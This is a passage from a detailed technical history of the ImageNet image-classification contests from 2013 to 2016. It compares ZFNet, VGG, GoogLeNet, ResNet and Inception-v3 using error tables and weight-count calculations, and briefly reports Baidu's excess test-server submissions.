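Adding filters to the middle layers cut the error by another half a point, but doubling the fully connected layers as well made the network overfit. Layer 7 contributed almost nothing despite its size, but removing four layers raised the error sharply. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a minimum depth mattered more than any particular layer.

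### Nine teams pass AlexNet

In 2012, SuperVision was the only team with a convolutional network. In 2013, within 14 months of AlexNet's deadline, 16 of the 18 classification teams in ImageNet's results used one, and nine teams had a lower error than AlexNet's 16.4 percent.

| Team | Provided-data error (%) | Main additions to AlexNet's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 11.7 | Design chosen with the help of visualisation |
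| NUS (National University of Singapore) | 12.95 | Larger networks, combined with older methods |
| ZF (NYU) | 13.5 | Design chosen with the help of visualisation |
| Andrew Howard | 13.55 | More ways of altering the images |
| OverFeat (NYU) | 14.2 | Network applied across the whole image at several sizes |
| UvA-Euvision (Amsterdam) | 14.3 | 76 million weights, 300 passes through the training images |
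| Adobe | 15.2 | Extra test patches around eye-catching regions |
| VGG (Oxford) | 15.2 | Combined with a layered version of Fisher vectors |
| CognitiveVision (Microsoft and Harbin) | 16.1 | Training on broad categories first, then on finer ones |

The field moved this fast partly because Krizhevsky had released his code. Howard, who competed alone, started from it, NUS thanked Krizhevsky for it, and Zeiler and Fergus based their program on it. The hardware was also cheap. ZFNet took about 12 days to train on one graphics processor.

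Some teams that used convolutional networks still did poorly. A Berkeley team that tried to reproduce AlexNet as a single network had an error of 19.2 percent. Trimps-Soushen, a Chinese police research institute that would win in 2016, trained a small network for two days and came second to last. Its error of 26.2 percent was no better than that of the best hand-designed system of 2012.

Hand-designed features were still improving. NUS also submitted an entry that used only older methods, with an error of 22.4 percent, almost four points below the best such result in 2012. But the convolutional networks improved more, so their lead grew from 9.8 to 10.6 points. The University of Tokyo group that came second in 2012 stayed with Fisher vectors, cut its error from 26.2 to 24.4 percent and finished fourteenth.

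### Refinement or a new idea?

The 2013 entries look like refinements of a single design. Howard's is the clearest case because he barely changed the network. *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (Howard, 2013) points out that AlexNet's central square leaves out roughly 30 percent of a photograph's pixels, which can include a cat's ears and tail. Howard cut training patches from the whole photograph and randomly varied the contrast, brightness and colour. For each test image, he combined predictions from up to 90 patches, at three sizes, instead of AlexNet's ten. These changes cut the validation error of a single network from 18.2 to 15.9 percent. That is more than Zeiler and Fergus gained by redesigning the early layers, and the two improvements could probably have been combined. Doubling the fully connected layers gained Howard only 0.1 points.

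*OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013) used a more original method, but the method contributed less to the score than one might expect. The team ran the network over the entire photograph instead of a few patches. A convolutional layer already slides its filters across the image, so a larger image produces a larger grid, and neighbouring windows share most of the computation. The fully connected layers can slide over that grid in the same way and give a set of category scores for each location. These locations were 36 pixels apart, so the object was often badly aligned with the window. The team therefore repeated the last pooling step at nine slightly different offsets, which reduced the spacing to 12 pixels. They then took each category's highest score at each image size and averaged these scores across sizes.

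With one network and one image size, the validation error was 17.1 percent. Finer spacing and six image sizes reduced it to 16.3 percent. A larger network with a stride of 2, which wasn't ready for the contest, had an error of 14.2 percent at four image sizes, against 16.4 percent for the contest version. Zeiler and Fergus made the same correction to the stride, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because Fergus worked on both systems. The sliding method mattered more for locating objects, and OverFeat won that task.

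NUS's convolutional networks alone had an error of 15.0 percent, and adding its older hand-designed system lowered this to 14.0 percent. The team then added a new step that corrected each prediction using the true labels of training and validation images on which its classifiers had given similar outputs. This lowered the error to 13.3 percent, and retraining on the validation images lowered it to 12.95 percent.

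Three members of the NUS team proposed a new network design in *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013). They followed each filter step with a small network that mixes the outputs of different filters at the same position. They also replaced the fully connected layers with a last layer that produced one grid per category, and used the average of each grid as that category's score. On CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny images, this averaging gave an error of 10.4 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for a fully connected layer with dropout. The paper came out in December 2013 with results only for small collections of images, and the team's description of its contest entry doesn't mention the design.

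## 2014: GoogLeNet and VGG bring the error to about 7 percent

In 2014 the winning error fell from 11.7 to 6.66 percent, only nine months after the previous deadline. This relative drop of 43 percent was larger than AlexNet's 36 percent in 2012. The winner was GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network from a Google team of eight. The organisers also compared it with human annotators. Szegedy explained in *Building a deeper understanding of images* (2014) that the team named it in homage to LeNet, an early convolutional network by Yann LeCun. Two of the eight had competed for other teams the year before, Pierre Sermanet with OverFeat and Yangqing Jia with the Berkeley copy of AlexNet.

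VGG, from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, came second with 7.32 percent, misclassifying 669 more of the 100,000 test images than GoogLeNet. The gap is small compared with the year's improvement, but it isn't due to chance, since the 99.9 percent confidence intervals that Russakovsky and colleagues computed for the two entries don't overlap. After the contest, the group reduced its test error to 6.8 percent, still slightly above GoogLeNet's.

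VGG won the localisation task with an error of 25.3 percent, against GoogLeNet's 26.4. In the 2014 results published by ImageNet, GoogLeNet's good scores in classification and localisation came from different entries. The entry that won classification did not predict bounding boxes, and the entries that did well at localisation had classification errors of 12.7 percent or more. VGG's best classification entry also did well at localisation.

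### VGG's small filters

Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, the two-person VGG team, kept AlexNet's general plan and added layers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* describes their filters, nearly all of which were 3 × 3 and moved one pixel at a time. The first layers of AlexNet and ZFNet had used much larger filters and longer strides. Five pooling steps shrank VGG's grid from 224 positions across to 7, while the number of filters per layer rose from 64 to 512.

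Stacking layers of small filters makes each output value depend on a larger area of the image. With two 3 × 3 layers, a value in the second depends on a 3 × 3 block of values in the first, and each of those depends on its own 3 × 3 block of the input. These input blocks overlap and together cover 5 × 5 positions. A third layer widens this to 7 × 7.

The stack also needs fewer weights than one large filter. Suppose that every layer receives $C$ channels (the outputs of $C$ filters in the layer before) and produces $C$ channels. The counts for three small layers and one large layer are then

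$$3\times(3\times 3\times C\times C)=27C^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 7\times 7\times C\times C=49C^2$$

With 256 channels, three 3 × 3 layers need 1.77 million weights, 45 percent fewer than the 3.21 million in one 7 × 7 layer. Two 3 × 3 layers with $C$ channels need $18C^2$ weights, 28 percent fewer than the $25C^2$ in one 5 × 5 layer.

Each small layer also ends in a rectified linear unit, so the stack applies three of them where the large layer applies one. Filtering is only multiplication and addition, so without the rectified units in between, a single 7 × 7 layer could do anything that three 3 × 3 layers could.

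Deep networks were hard to train from scratch because badly chosen random weights can make the gradients that guide the updates too unstable for the network to learn. Simonyan and Zisserman therefore trained an 11-layer network first, then copied its first four convolutional layers and its three fully connected layers into the deeper networks as a starting point. After the contest, they found they could have skipped this step by using a better formula for the random starting weights.

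### What extra depth gained

The VGG team trained a series of networks that differed mainly in depth and all ended in the same three fully connected layers. The table gives the top-5 error of single networks on the validation set. For the first error column, the team scaled every training image so that its shorter side was 256 pixels. For the second, they scaled each image's shorter side to a random length between 256 and 512 pixels.

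| Network | Layers with weights | Error, fixed scale (%) | Error, random scale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 10.4 | – |
| B | 13 | 9.9 | – |
| C | 16, three of them with 1 × 1 filters | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| D | 16 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| E | 19 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

Going from 11 to 16 layers cut the error by 1.6 points. Going from 16 to 19 made little difference, with the 19-layer network slightly worse at one setting and slightly better at the other. Simonyan and Zisserman concluded that the benefit levelled off at 19 layers on this data, but thought even deeper networks might help on larger datasets.

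Networks C and D have the same number of layers, but three of C's use 1 × 1 filters, which cover one position at a time and can't detect a pattern across neighbouring positions. C had a lower error than B, so the additional layers helped even with 1 × 1 filters, but D's error was lower still. The team also replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers in B with a single 5 × 5 layer. The top-1 error of this shallower network was 7 percent higher. A 5 × 5 layer covers the same area as two 3 × 3 layers, so B's advantage must have come from using two layers instead of one.

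They also tried AlexNet's response normalisation on network A, but it didn't help. The error was 10.5 percent with it and 10.4 percent without. In AlexNet, it had reduced the error by 1.2 points.

The experiment doesn't show that depth was responsible for all of VGG's progress. Even the 11-layer network A, on its own, had a lower error than Clarifai's winning ensemble of 2013. Its validation error was 5.6 points below the 16.0 percent of the best eight-layer network in the ZFNet paper, a gap more than three times the improvement from adding the next five layers. Network A had three more layers than ZFNet, but it also had smaller filters and a much finer first grid, and at test time it processed the whole photograph instead of ten patches. The VGG team didn't test these differences separately.

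Training at random scales lowered the error by another 0.6 to 1.0 points, but most of that improvement came too late for the contest. A single network took two to three weeks to train on four graphics processors. By the deadline, the team had trained only one network at random scales, adjusting only its fully connected layers. Finishing this work accounts for much of the later improvement from 7.3 to 6.8 percent.

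### GoogLeNet and the Inception module

An object may fill a photograph or take up a small corner of it, so no single filter size suits every image. GoogLeNet's building block, the Inception module, therefore applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters to the same input, along with a 3 × 3 pooling step, and stacks the outputs into one grid for the next module. Training determines how much each filter size contributes.

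Large filters over many channels need a lot of weights, so GoogLeNet first reduces the number of channels with 1 × 1 filters. At each position, a 1 × 1 filter computes a weighted sum of all the channels, so 16 such filters turn 192 channels into 16. This way of mixing channels came from *Network In Network*, the Singapore team's 2013 design.

The first Inception module receives a grid of 28 × 28 positions with 192 channels. Its 5 × 5 branch has 32 filters. Applied directly to the input, they would need

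$$5\times 5\times 192\times 32=153{,}600$$

weights. With a reduction to 16 channels first, the branch needs

$$(192\times 16)+(5\times 5\times 16\times 32)=3{,}072+12{,}800=15{,}872$$

which is about a tenth as many. The network uses each weight at all 784 positions, so the number of multiplications also falls, from 120 million to 12 million. The whole module looks like this:

| Branch | Filters that reduce the channels | Main filters | Output channels | Weights |
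|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | – | 64 | 64 | 12,288 |
| 3 × 3 | 96 | 128 | 128 | 129,024 |
| 5 × 5 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 15,872 |
| Pooling | 32, after the pooling | – | 32 | 6,144 |
| Total | | | 256 | 163,328 |

Without the 1 × 1 reductions, the module would need 387,072 weights. It would also output 416 channels instead of 256, because the pooling branch would output all 192 of its input channels. The next module would then have more channels to process and would output even more, and this growth would continue through GoogLeNet's nine successive modules.

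The reduction discards information, since 16 numbers can't hold everything that 192 can. It works if many of the channels respond to similar things, and GoogLeNet's result suggests that they do. The team told ImageNet that the design drew on the Hebbian principle, the idea from neuroscience that neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. In the network, this meant grouping channels that tend to respond together. The team cautioned that the principle might not be the reason the network worked well.

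The 22 layers consist of three ordinary convolutional layers, two for each of the nine modules, and a final layer that scores the categories. Between the last module and the final layer, GoogLeNet averages each channel over the remaining 7 × 7 grid. This leaves 1,024 numbers, so the final layer needs only about a million weights to turn them into 1,000 scores.

To help train such a deep network, the team attached auxiliary classifiers to two of the middle modules. Each was a small network that predicted the object from the output of the layers before it. During training, the team added the classifiers' errors to the main error, each weighted at 30 percent, so the early layers received corrections from a nearby classifier as well as from the end of the network. The team removed both classifiers for the test. Later experiments at Google showed a benefit of only about half a percentage point,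 which one classifier was enough to achieve.

### Twenty times fewer weights

GoogLeNet and VGG had similar errors but very different sizes. The counts below are calculated from the layer sizes and leave out the auxiliary classifiers.

| Network | Layers with weights | Convolutional weights | Fully connected weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 2.3 million | 58.6 million | 61 million |
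| VGG, network D | 16 | 14.7 million | 123.6 million | 138 million |
| VGG, network E | 19 | 20.0 million | 123.6 million | 144 million |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 6.0 million | 1.0 million | 7 million |

GoogLeNet has about a ninth of AlexNet's weights and a twentieth of those in VGG's network D. (The figure of 5 million that often appears for GoogLeNet goes back to the team's statement that it had twelve times fewer weights than AlexNet. The layer sizes don't bear this out.)

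Almost all of the difference comes from the fully connected layers. In VGG, the first of these takes in a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels and has 4,096 units, so it alone has 103 million weights. Adding depth took far fewer weights, and VGG's network E has only 8 percent more than network A despite having eight more layers.

### The rest of the leading group

Clarifai didn't return in 2014, but nine teams using only the supplied images beat its 2013 error of 11.7 percent. The table shows the top six, with 2013 results for those that competed that year.

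| Team | Error in 2013 (%) | Error in 2014 (%) | Layers in the main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | – | 6.66 | 22 |
| VGG | 15.2 | 7.32 | 16 to 19 |
| MSRA (Microsoft Research) | – | 8.06 | 10 |
| Andrew Howard | 13.6 | 8.11 | 10 |
| DeeperVision | – | 9.51 | 10 or more |
| NUS (with Samsung in 2014) | 12.95 | 9.79 | 14 |

Howard came fourth in both years, with an error of 13.6 percent in 2013 and 8.1 percent in 2014. The median team's error fell less, from 17.6 to 14.2 percent, and a third of the teams still didn't match AlexNet's result from 2012. Of the 22 teams that classified with the supplied images alone, 21 used convolutional networks. The other team, from the University of Isfahan, had an error of 99.5 percent, which is what random guessing would give, so it had probably mixed up the category numbers in its submission.

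Fully connected layers need a fixed number of inputs, so earlier networks usually cut a square of fixed size out of every photograph. Microsoft's entry, described in *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), changed the last pooling step instead. The network divides the final grid into 6 × 6, 3 × 3, 2 × 2 and 1 × 1 sections, 50 in all, and keeps each filter's largest value in each section. The sections grow with the image, so their number stays the same and the network can process photographs of any size or shape.

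This pooling lowered the validation error of Microsoft's best single network from 11.97 to 11.12 percent, and training at two image sizes lowered it further to 10.95. Adding two convolutional layers had lowered the error more than both of these changes together. Without the new pooling, a network with five convolutional layers had an error of 13.52 percent, and a version with seven had 11.97, a difference of 1.55 points.

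Howard had barely changed AlexNet's design in 2013. In 2014 he started from a deeper and wider version of ZFNet, with seven convolutional layers instead of five. It took more than six weeks to train on one graphics processor, so instead of training several networks from scratch, he retrained copies of it for larger and smaller images, which took about a third of the time each. The combined networks had an error of 8.92 percent. Howard then corrected predictions with the help of similar validation images and retrained on the validation set. Both steps, which NUS had used in 2013, lowered the error to 8.11 percent together.

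The teams quickly adopted each other's ideas. Szegedy credited Howard's methods of sampling images for part of GoogLeNet's success, and the Inception module depends on 1 × 1 filters that NUS had published. NUS used its own design in 2014 and came sixth.

### Why two different networks came so close

Simonyan and Zisserman say the VGG and Google teams developed their networks independently. VGG's was a plain stack of filters of the same size with an enormous fully connected layer at the end, while GoogLeNet had parallel branches and hardly any fully connected weights. VGG had about twenty times as many weights as GoogLeNet, so the number of weights wasn't what made them good. Both used small filters and were at least twice as deep as AlexNet.

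Their order was also less settled than the contest result suggests. Each team's entry averaged the predictions of seven networks. When Simonyan and Zisserman later compared single networks, VGG's error was 7.0 percent and GoogLeNet's was 7.9, though VGG had had extra months of training. VGG might well have won with a later deadline, so the result is weak evidence that the Inception module was the better design, although GoogLeNet did use fewer parameters and less computation.

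Most of the year's progress didn't require great depth, however. Without GoogLeNet and VGG, Microsoft would have won with 8.06 percent, and the winning error would still have fallen by 31 percent. Microsoft's best network was only two layers deeper than AlexNet. The number of layers is also a poor guide to accuracy on its own. The NUS network had 14 layers, but many of them used 1 × 1 filters, and it did worse than the ten-layer networks of Microsoft and Howard. This fits VGG's finding that 1 × 1 layers help less than 3 × 3 ones.

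The leading systems also seem to have had trouble with the same categories. For each of the 1,000 categories, Russakovsky and colleagues picked the most accurate entry from 2012 to 2014. Together, these picks had an error of 5.4 percent, only 1.3 points below GoogLeNet's, even though choosing the best of so many entries after the fact makes the error look lower. For 121 categories, at least one entry got every image right. The most difficult categories included see-through or metallic objects such as water bottles and hooks, along with velvet and restaurants. In the hardest category, no entry got more than 59 percent of the images right.

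## 2015: ResNet reaches 3.6 percent

In 2015 the winning error fell from 6.66 to 3.57 percent. This relative drop of 46 percent was the largest of any contest, though the teams also had the longest gap between contests, 15 months. A team of four from Microsoft Research won with ResNet, a design that made it possible to train networks with 152 layers. A Google team with a very different network got 14 more images wrong.

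### Results published between the contests

More than half of the improvement was public by February 2015. Researchers could submit predictions for the test images to ImageNet's server between contests, so those results are directly comparable with the winning entries.

| Date | Team | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet, contest winner) | 6.66 |
| January 2015 | Baidu | 5.98 |
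| February 2015 | Microsoft | 4.94 |
| February 2015 | Google | 4.82 |
| November 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet, contest winner) | 3.57 |

The Microsoft result came first, on 6 February. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described an ensemble of six networks, similar to VGG's but with up to 22 layers. Instead of replacing negative sums with zero, these networks multiplied them by a small number learned in training. He and colleagues called this the parametric rectified linear unit, or PReLU. It lowered the validation error of a 19-layer network only from 6.51 to 6.28 percent. Adding filters to every layer of a 22-layer network helped more, lowering the error from 6.27 to 5.71 percent. Even without PReLU, the 19-layer network beat VGG's best result of 7.1 percent. He and colleagues credited this mainly to their way of training it from scratch.

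That depended on a new formula for the random starting weights. Each value in a layer is a sum of $n$ products of a weight and an input, so its variance grows with $n$ and with the variance of the weights. The rectified linear unit then sets about half of the values to zero, which halves the signal's strength. Together, these effects multiply the variance by $\tfrac{1}{2}n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$ at every layer. An older formula ignored the rectifier and made this factor one half, so 30 layers would shrink the variance about a billionfold. The new formula makes the factor 1:

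$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)=1,\qquad\text{so the weights need a standard deviation of }\sqrt{2/n}$$

For a 3 × 3 filter over 256 channels, $n$ is 2,304 and the standard deviation is 0.029. The gradients that travel back through the network follow nearly the same rule. He and colleagues calculated that with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer, the gradient in VGG's 13-layer network would be about 17,000 times too small when it reached the second layer. This probably explains why the VGG team had to start its deeper networks from a trained shallower one.

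Google's result followed later in February. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, dealt with a related problem. Good starting weights set the right scale only at the outset. As training changes the early layers, the values that reach the later layers drift, and the later layers have to keep adjusting. Batch normalisation rescales each channel at every training step:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta$$

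Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance over all positions in the current batch of images, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6, they become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. If an update doubles the weights that produced them, the values become 4, 8 and 12, but the rescaled values stay the same. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so it can restore the original scale where that works better. For the test, the program uses fixed averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from training, so the prediction for one photograph doesn't depend on the others.

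Because the scale no longer grows out of control, training can use much larger updates. A revised version of GoogLeNet needed 31 million steps to reach a top-1 error of 27.8 percent. With batch normalisation, updates five times as large and a few smaller changes, it needed 2.1 million. Updates of that size had made the weights overflow in the original network. With updates 30 times as large, the top-1 error fell to 25.2 percent, and an ensemble of six such networks had a top-5 error of 4.82 percent. Ioffe and Szegedy left open the precise effect of batch normalisation on the gradients.

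Baidu claimed an even lower error, 4.58 percent, in May 2015. According to Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015), the company had to withdraw the claim and apologise, and was banned from the contest for a year. ImageNet had found that a Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, including more than 40 times in five days in March, despite a limit of two submissions a week. Choosing the luckiest of 200 equally good systems would lower the measured error by roughly 0.18 points at most, but tuning a system between submissions could lower it further. It is therefore hard to say how much of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google was real. Baidu's January result of 5.98 percent also dates from the period of excess submissions.

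Excluding Baidu, the error fell by 28 percent from August 2014 to February 2015, then by another 26 percent by the November contest. The contest results show these two similar drops as one large drop.

### Deeper networks with higher training error

Better starting weights and batch normalisation made deep networks trainable, but not more accurate than shallower ones. In February, the Microsoft team's 30-layer network had an error of 16.6 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for a similar 14-layer network. The team therefore made its networks wider rather than deeper.

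Later that year, the same four researchers published *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They compared two "plain" networks, simple stacks of mostly 3 × 3 layers, one with 18 layers and the other with 34. Both used batch normalisation and the new starting weights. The 34-layer network had a higher error on the training images as well as the validation images, so overfitting can't be the explanation. Plain networks with 20 and 56 layers showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny images.

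This is odd, because a deeper network can always produce the same output as a shallower one. A trained 18-layer network becomes a 34-layer network with exactly the same error if you insert 16 layers that pass on their input unchanged. So a 34-layer network at least as good as the 18-layer one exists, but training did not produce it.

Kaiming He and colleagues checked for vanishing gradients, an obvious possible cause, but the gradients were a healthy size. Training for three times as long didn't solve the problem either. They guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later work.

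### How the shortcut works

ResNet makes it easy for a layer to do nothing. It groups the layers into blocks, and adds each block's input to its output:

$$y=F(x)+x$$

In this formula, $x$ is the block's input and $F(x)$ is what the block's two or three layers compute from it. The shortcut is the connection that carries $x$ around these layers. The layers only have to learn the difference between the input and the desired output, which is the "residual" in the name.

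Suppose a block receives the values 3, 0 and 5, and the best output would be 3.1, 0 and 4.8. Two plain layers would have to learn to reproduce all three values with small changes. With a shortcut, they only have to produce 0.1, 0 and −0.2. If the best output is the input itself, the weights can go to zero, which in a plain network would discard the input.

The shortcut itself has no weights, so it allows a clean comparison. He and colleagues trained the two plain networks again with shortcuts added and nothing else changed. These are the top-1 errors on the validation set:

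| Layers | Plain network (%) | With shortcuts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts made training faster but barely changed the final error. At 34 layers, they cut the top-1 error by 3.5 points and the top-5 error from 10.0 to 7.8 percent. The shortcuts therefore seem to help by letting a network benefit from more layers, rather than by improving recognition directly.

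At three points the network halves its grid and doubles its number of channels, so $x$ and $F(x)$ have different shapes and cannot be added directly. The team tried filling the missing channels with zeros and producing them with 1 × 1 filters. In the 34-layer network, the filters gave a top-5 error 0.3 points lower than zeros did. Using such filters on every shortcut lowered the error by less than 0.1 points more, so the unweighted shortcuts provide nearly all of the benefit.

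The explanation assumes that most blocks need to change their input only a little. Measurements on CIFAR-10 support this. Layers in networks with shortcuts generally had weaker outputs than those in plain networks, and the outputs were weaker still in deeper networks. Shortcuts were already in use before ResNet. In the recently published "highway networks", learned gates control how much of the input the shortcut lets through. These networks had not shown any improvement beyond 100 layers.

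### Results for 50, 101 and 152 layers

For its deepest networks, the Microsoft team used cheaper blocks of three layers. The first has 1 × 1 filters that reduce 256 channels to 64, the second applies 3 × 3 filters to those 64, and the third uses 1 × 1 filters to restore the 256. Such a block has

$$(256\times 64)+(3\times 3\times 64\times 64)+(64\times 256)=69{,}632$$

weights. Two ordinary 3 × 3 layers with 256 channels would have 1.18 million, about 17 times as many. GoogLeNet had saved computation in a similar way in 2014.

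The table gives errors for single networks on the validation set, averaged over ten patches per image.

| Layers | Multiplications per patch (billions) | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 3.6 | 24.52 | 7.46 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 22.85 | 6.71 |
| 101 | 7.6 | 21.75 | 6.05 |
| 152 | 11.3 | 21.43 | 5.71 |

The error kept falling with depth, but by less each time. Going from 34 to 50 layers cut it by 0.75 points with almost no extra computation. Going from 101 to 152 layers cut it by 0.34 points and increased computation by half. The 152-layer network needed only about a fifth of the multiplications of Microsoft's widest network from February, whose error on the same test was 7.38 percent. Testing the 152-layer network on more patches and image sizes lowered its error to 4.49 percent, and the contest entry averaged six networks to reach 3.57 percent.

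Adding layers still stopped helping at some point, at least on small image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with 110 layers had a test error of 6.4 percent and one with 1,202 layers had 7.9 percent. Both had learned the training images almost perfectly, so this time He and colleagues attributed the deeper network's higher error to overfitting.

### A lead of 14 images

Google's ReCeption entry finished just behind Microsoft's, with 3,581 errors to 3,567. ImageNet lists six people on the Google team, including Christian Szegedy and Sergey Ioffe, and describes the entry as four networks of the "next generation" of the Inception design.

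This was almost certainly the network that Google published that December as Inception-v3. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) reports a test error of 3.58 percent for an ensemble of four models. The team could only have got that number from the contest. The following February, Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* that they had used the test server only twice in the previous year, once for the batch normalisation paper and once for the contest.

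Only images that exactly one of the two systems got wrong affect the lead. If the systems are equally good, each of these images is like a coin toss, and the standard deviation of the lead is the square root of the number of these images. ImageNet didn't publish that number, but we can calculate the lead's significance for different amounts of overlap between the systems' errors.

| Share of Microsoft's errors that ReCeption also made | Images that exactly one got wrong | Standard deviation of the lead | Lead of 14 in standard deviations |
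|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,580 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 2,154 | 46 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 728 | 27 | 0.5 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 7 | 2.0 |

At any plausible overlap, chance alone would usually produce a difference like this lead of 14 images. Microsoft's own entries differed by more. Its third ensemble had an error of 3.69 percent, which is 123 more images wrong than its best.

Microsoft had a large lead in localisation, with an error of 9.0 percent against 12.3 percent for the runner-up, Trimps-Soushen, and 19.6 percent for ReCeption. Microsoft also won the detection task and two tasks in COCO, a separate contest, which helps explain why people remember ResNet and not ReCeption.

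### Inception-v3 had no shortcuts

The residual block may not explain the whole drop in 2015, but *Deep Residual Learning*, the slides for Microsoft's contest talk by He, Zhang and colleagues, comes close to giving it all the credit. A chart titled "Revolution of Depth" shows the winning errors with the number of layers in each network, ending with ResNet's 152. It includes both VGG and GoogLeNet for 2014 but leaves out ReCeption.

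Inception-v3 had about 42 layers, needed less than half the computation of the 152-layer ResNet, and didn't add any block's input to its output. Google developed it through a series of smaller changes. The table shows their cumulative effect on the validation error of a single network, tested on one patch per image.

| Version | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) | Multiplications (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
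| Batch-normalised Inception, February 2015 | 25.2 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| New layout with smaller filters | 23.4 | – | 3.8 |
| Different rule for updating the weights | 23.1 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Label smoothing | 22.8 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| First 7 × 7 layer split into 3 × 3 layers | 21.6 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Batch normalisation throughout the auxiliary classifier | 21.2 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

The new layout extended VGG's idea of splitting large filters. For grids of medium size, it replaced a 7 × 7 filter with a 1 × 7 filter followed by a 7 × 1 filter, which together need 14 weights per pair of channels instead of 49. Label smoothing discouraged overconfidence by lowering the training target for the labelled category from a probability of 1 to 0.9001 and raising the target for each of the other 999 categories from 0 to 0.0001. No single change accounts for half of the improvement, and the two largest gains both came with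 extra computation.

Szegedy and colleagues at Google then compared versions of Inception with shortcuts to ordinary versions that needed similar amounts of computation. With predictions averaged over 144 patches of each image, Inception-v3 and its counterpart with shortcuts both had a top-5 error of 4.3 percent. A larger pair had errors of 3.8 percent without shortcuts and 3.7 percent with them. The shortcuts made training much faster, but the final error depended mainly on the size of the network. The team concluded that very deep networks could do well without shortcuts, but allowed that even deeper ones might need them.

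This seems to contradict Microsoft's experiment, in which a plain 34-layer network did badly. One likely reason is that Inception isn't a plain stack. Each module has several parallel branches, and the shortest is a single 1 × 1 layer, so a signal can skip some of the network's layers. He and colleagues describe one branch of the Inception module as a kind of shortcut. Microsoft's comparison shows that adding shortcuts to a deep plain stack makes it work well, but Google reached the same error with a network that wasn't a plain stack.

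The residual block was sufficient but not necessary for an error of 3.6 percent, since the winning error would have been 3.58 percent without Microsoft's entry. Batch normalisation is a better candidate for the invention behind the step, because both systems relied on it. It can't be the whole explanation, since Google already had it in February, when its error was 4.82 percent. The tie also doesn't prove that the designs were equally promising, because Microsoft had finished only two of its 152-layer networks by the deadline and filled its ensemble with shallower ones.

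### Five teams below 5.1 percent

Five teams using only the supplied images had errors below 5.1 percent, the error Russakovsky and colleagues had measured for a trained human annotator. No team had done so in 2014.

| Team | Error (%) | System |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3.57 | Six ResNets of different depths |
| ReCeption (Google) | 3.58 | Four Inception networks |
| Trimps-Soushen | 4.58 | Combination of 13 models |
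| Qualcomm Research | 4.87 | Nine Inception-style networks with batch normalisation |
| VUNO | 5.03 | Four networks, two of them similar to Microsoft's from February |

VUNO's error was below the human figure by only 66 images, about one standard error. A sixth team, Amax, had an error of 4.35 percent in the outside-data track.

The teams in third to fifth place had errors close to those Microsoft and Google had published in February, and had learned from that work. Qualcomm and VUNO cited the two papers as the basis for their networks, and Trimps-Soushen used both designs in its entry for a separate scene recognition task. If Microsoft and Google had not entered, Trimps-Soushen, which had come second to last in 2013, would have won, and the winning error would still have fallen by 31 percent.

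The rest of the field improved just as quickly, and the median team's error nearly halved, from 14.2 to 7.2 percent. Nine teams beat GoogLeNet's 6.66 percent, the same number that had beaten the previous winner in each of the two contests before. The last of the 23 teams had an error of 13.9 percent, which would have won in 2012.

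## 2016 and 2017: the last two contests and the limit set by wrong labels

In 2016 the winning error fell from 3.57 to 2.99 percent, and in 2017 it fell to 2.25 percent. These relative drops of 16 and 25 percent were the smallest since 2011. They may be smaller because progress in recognition slowed, but wrong test labels may also have contributed, since better recognition can't remove the errors they cause.

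### 2016: a winner built from existing designs

Trimps-Soushen, the Chinese police research institute, won with an error of 2.991 percent. According to the team's note to ImageNet, it combined the predictions of existing networks, namely Inception, Inception-ResNet, ResNet and Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer), weighting each network by its accuracy.

The ResNeXt team, which included Kaiming He, came second with 3.031 percent, and CU-DeepLink came third with 3.042. The winner's lead of 40 images could easily be luck. If the top two systems had 70 percent of their errors in common, the standard deviation of the lead would be about 43 images. ResNeXt submitted its best ensemble twice, and the version tuned on the validation images got 93 fewer test images wrong than the other, a difference more than twice the winner's lead.

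ResNeXt did have a new design. It kept ResNet's shortcuts but split the middle layer of each block into 32 groups of channels, each with its own filters. Filters that cover only 4 channels need few weights, so the middle layer could have 128 channels instead of 64. For a block with 256 input channels, the count is

$$(256\times 128)+(3\times 3\times 4\times 128)+(128\times 256)=70{,}144$$

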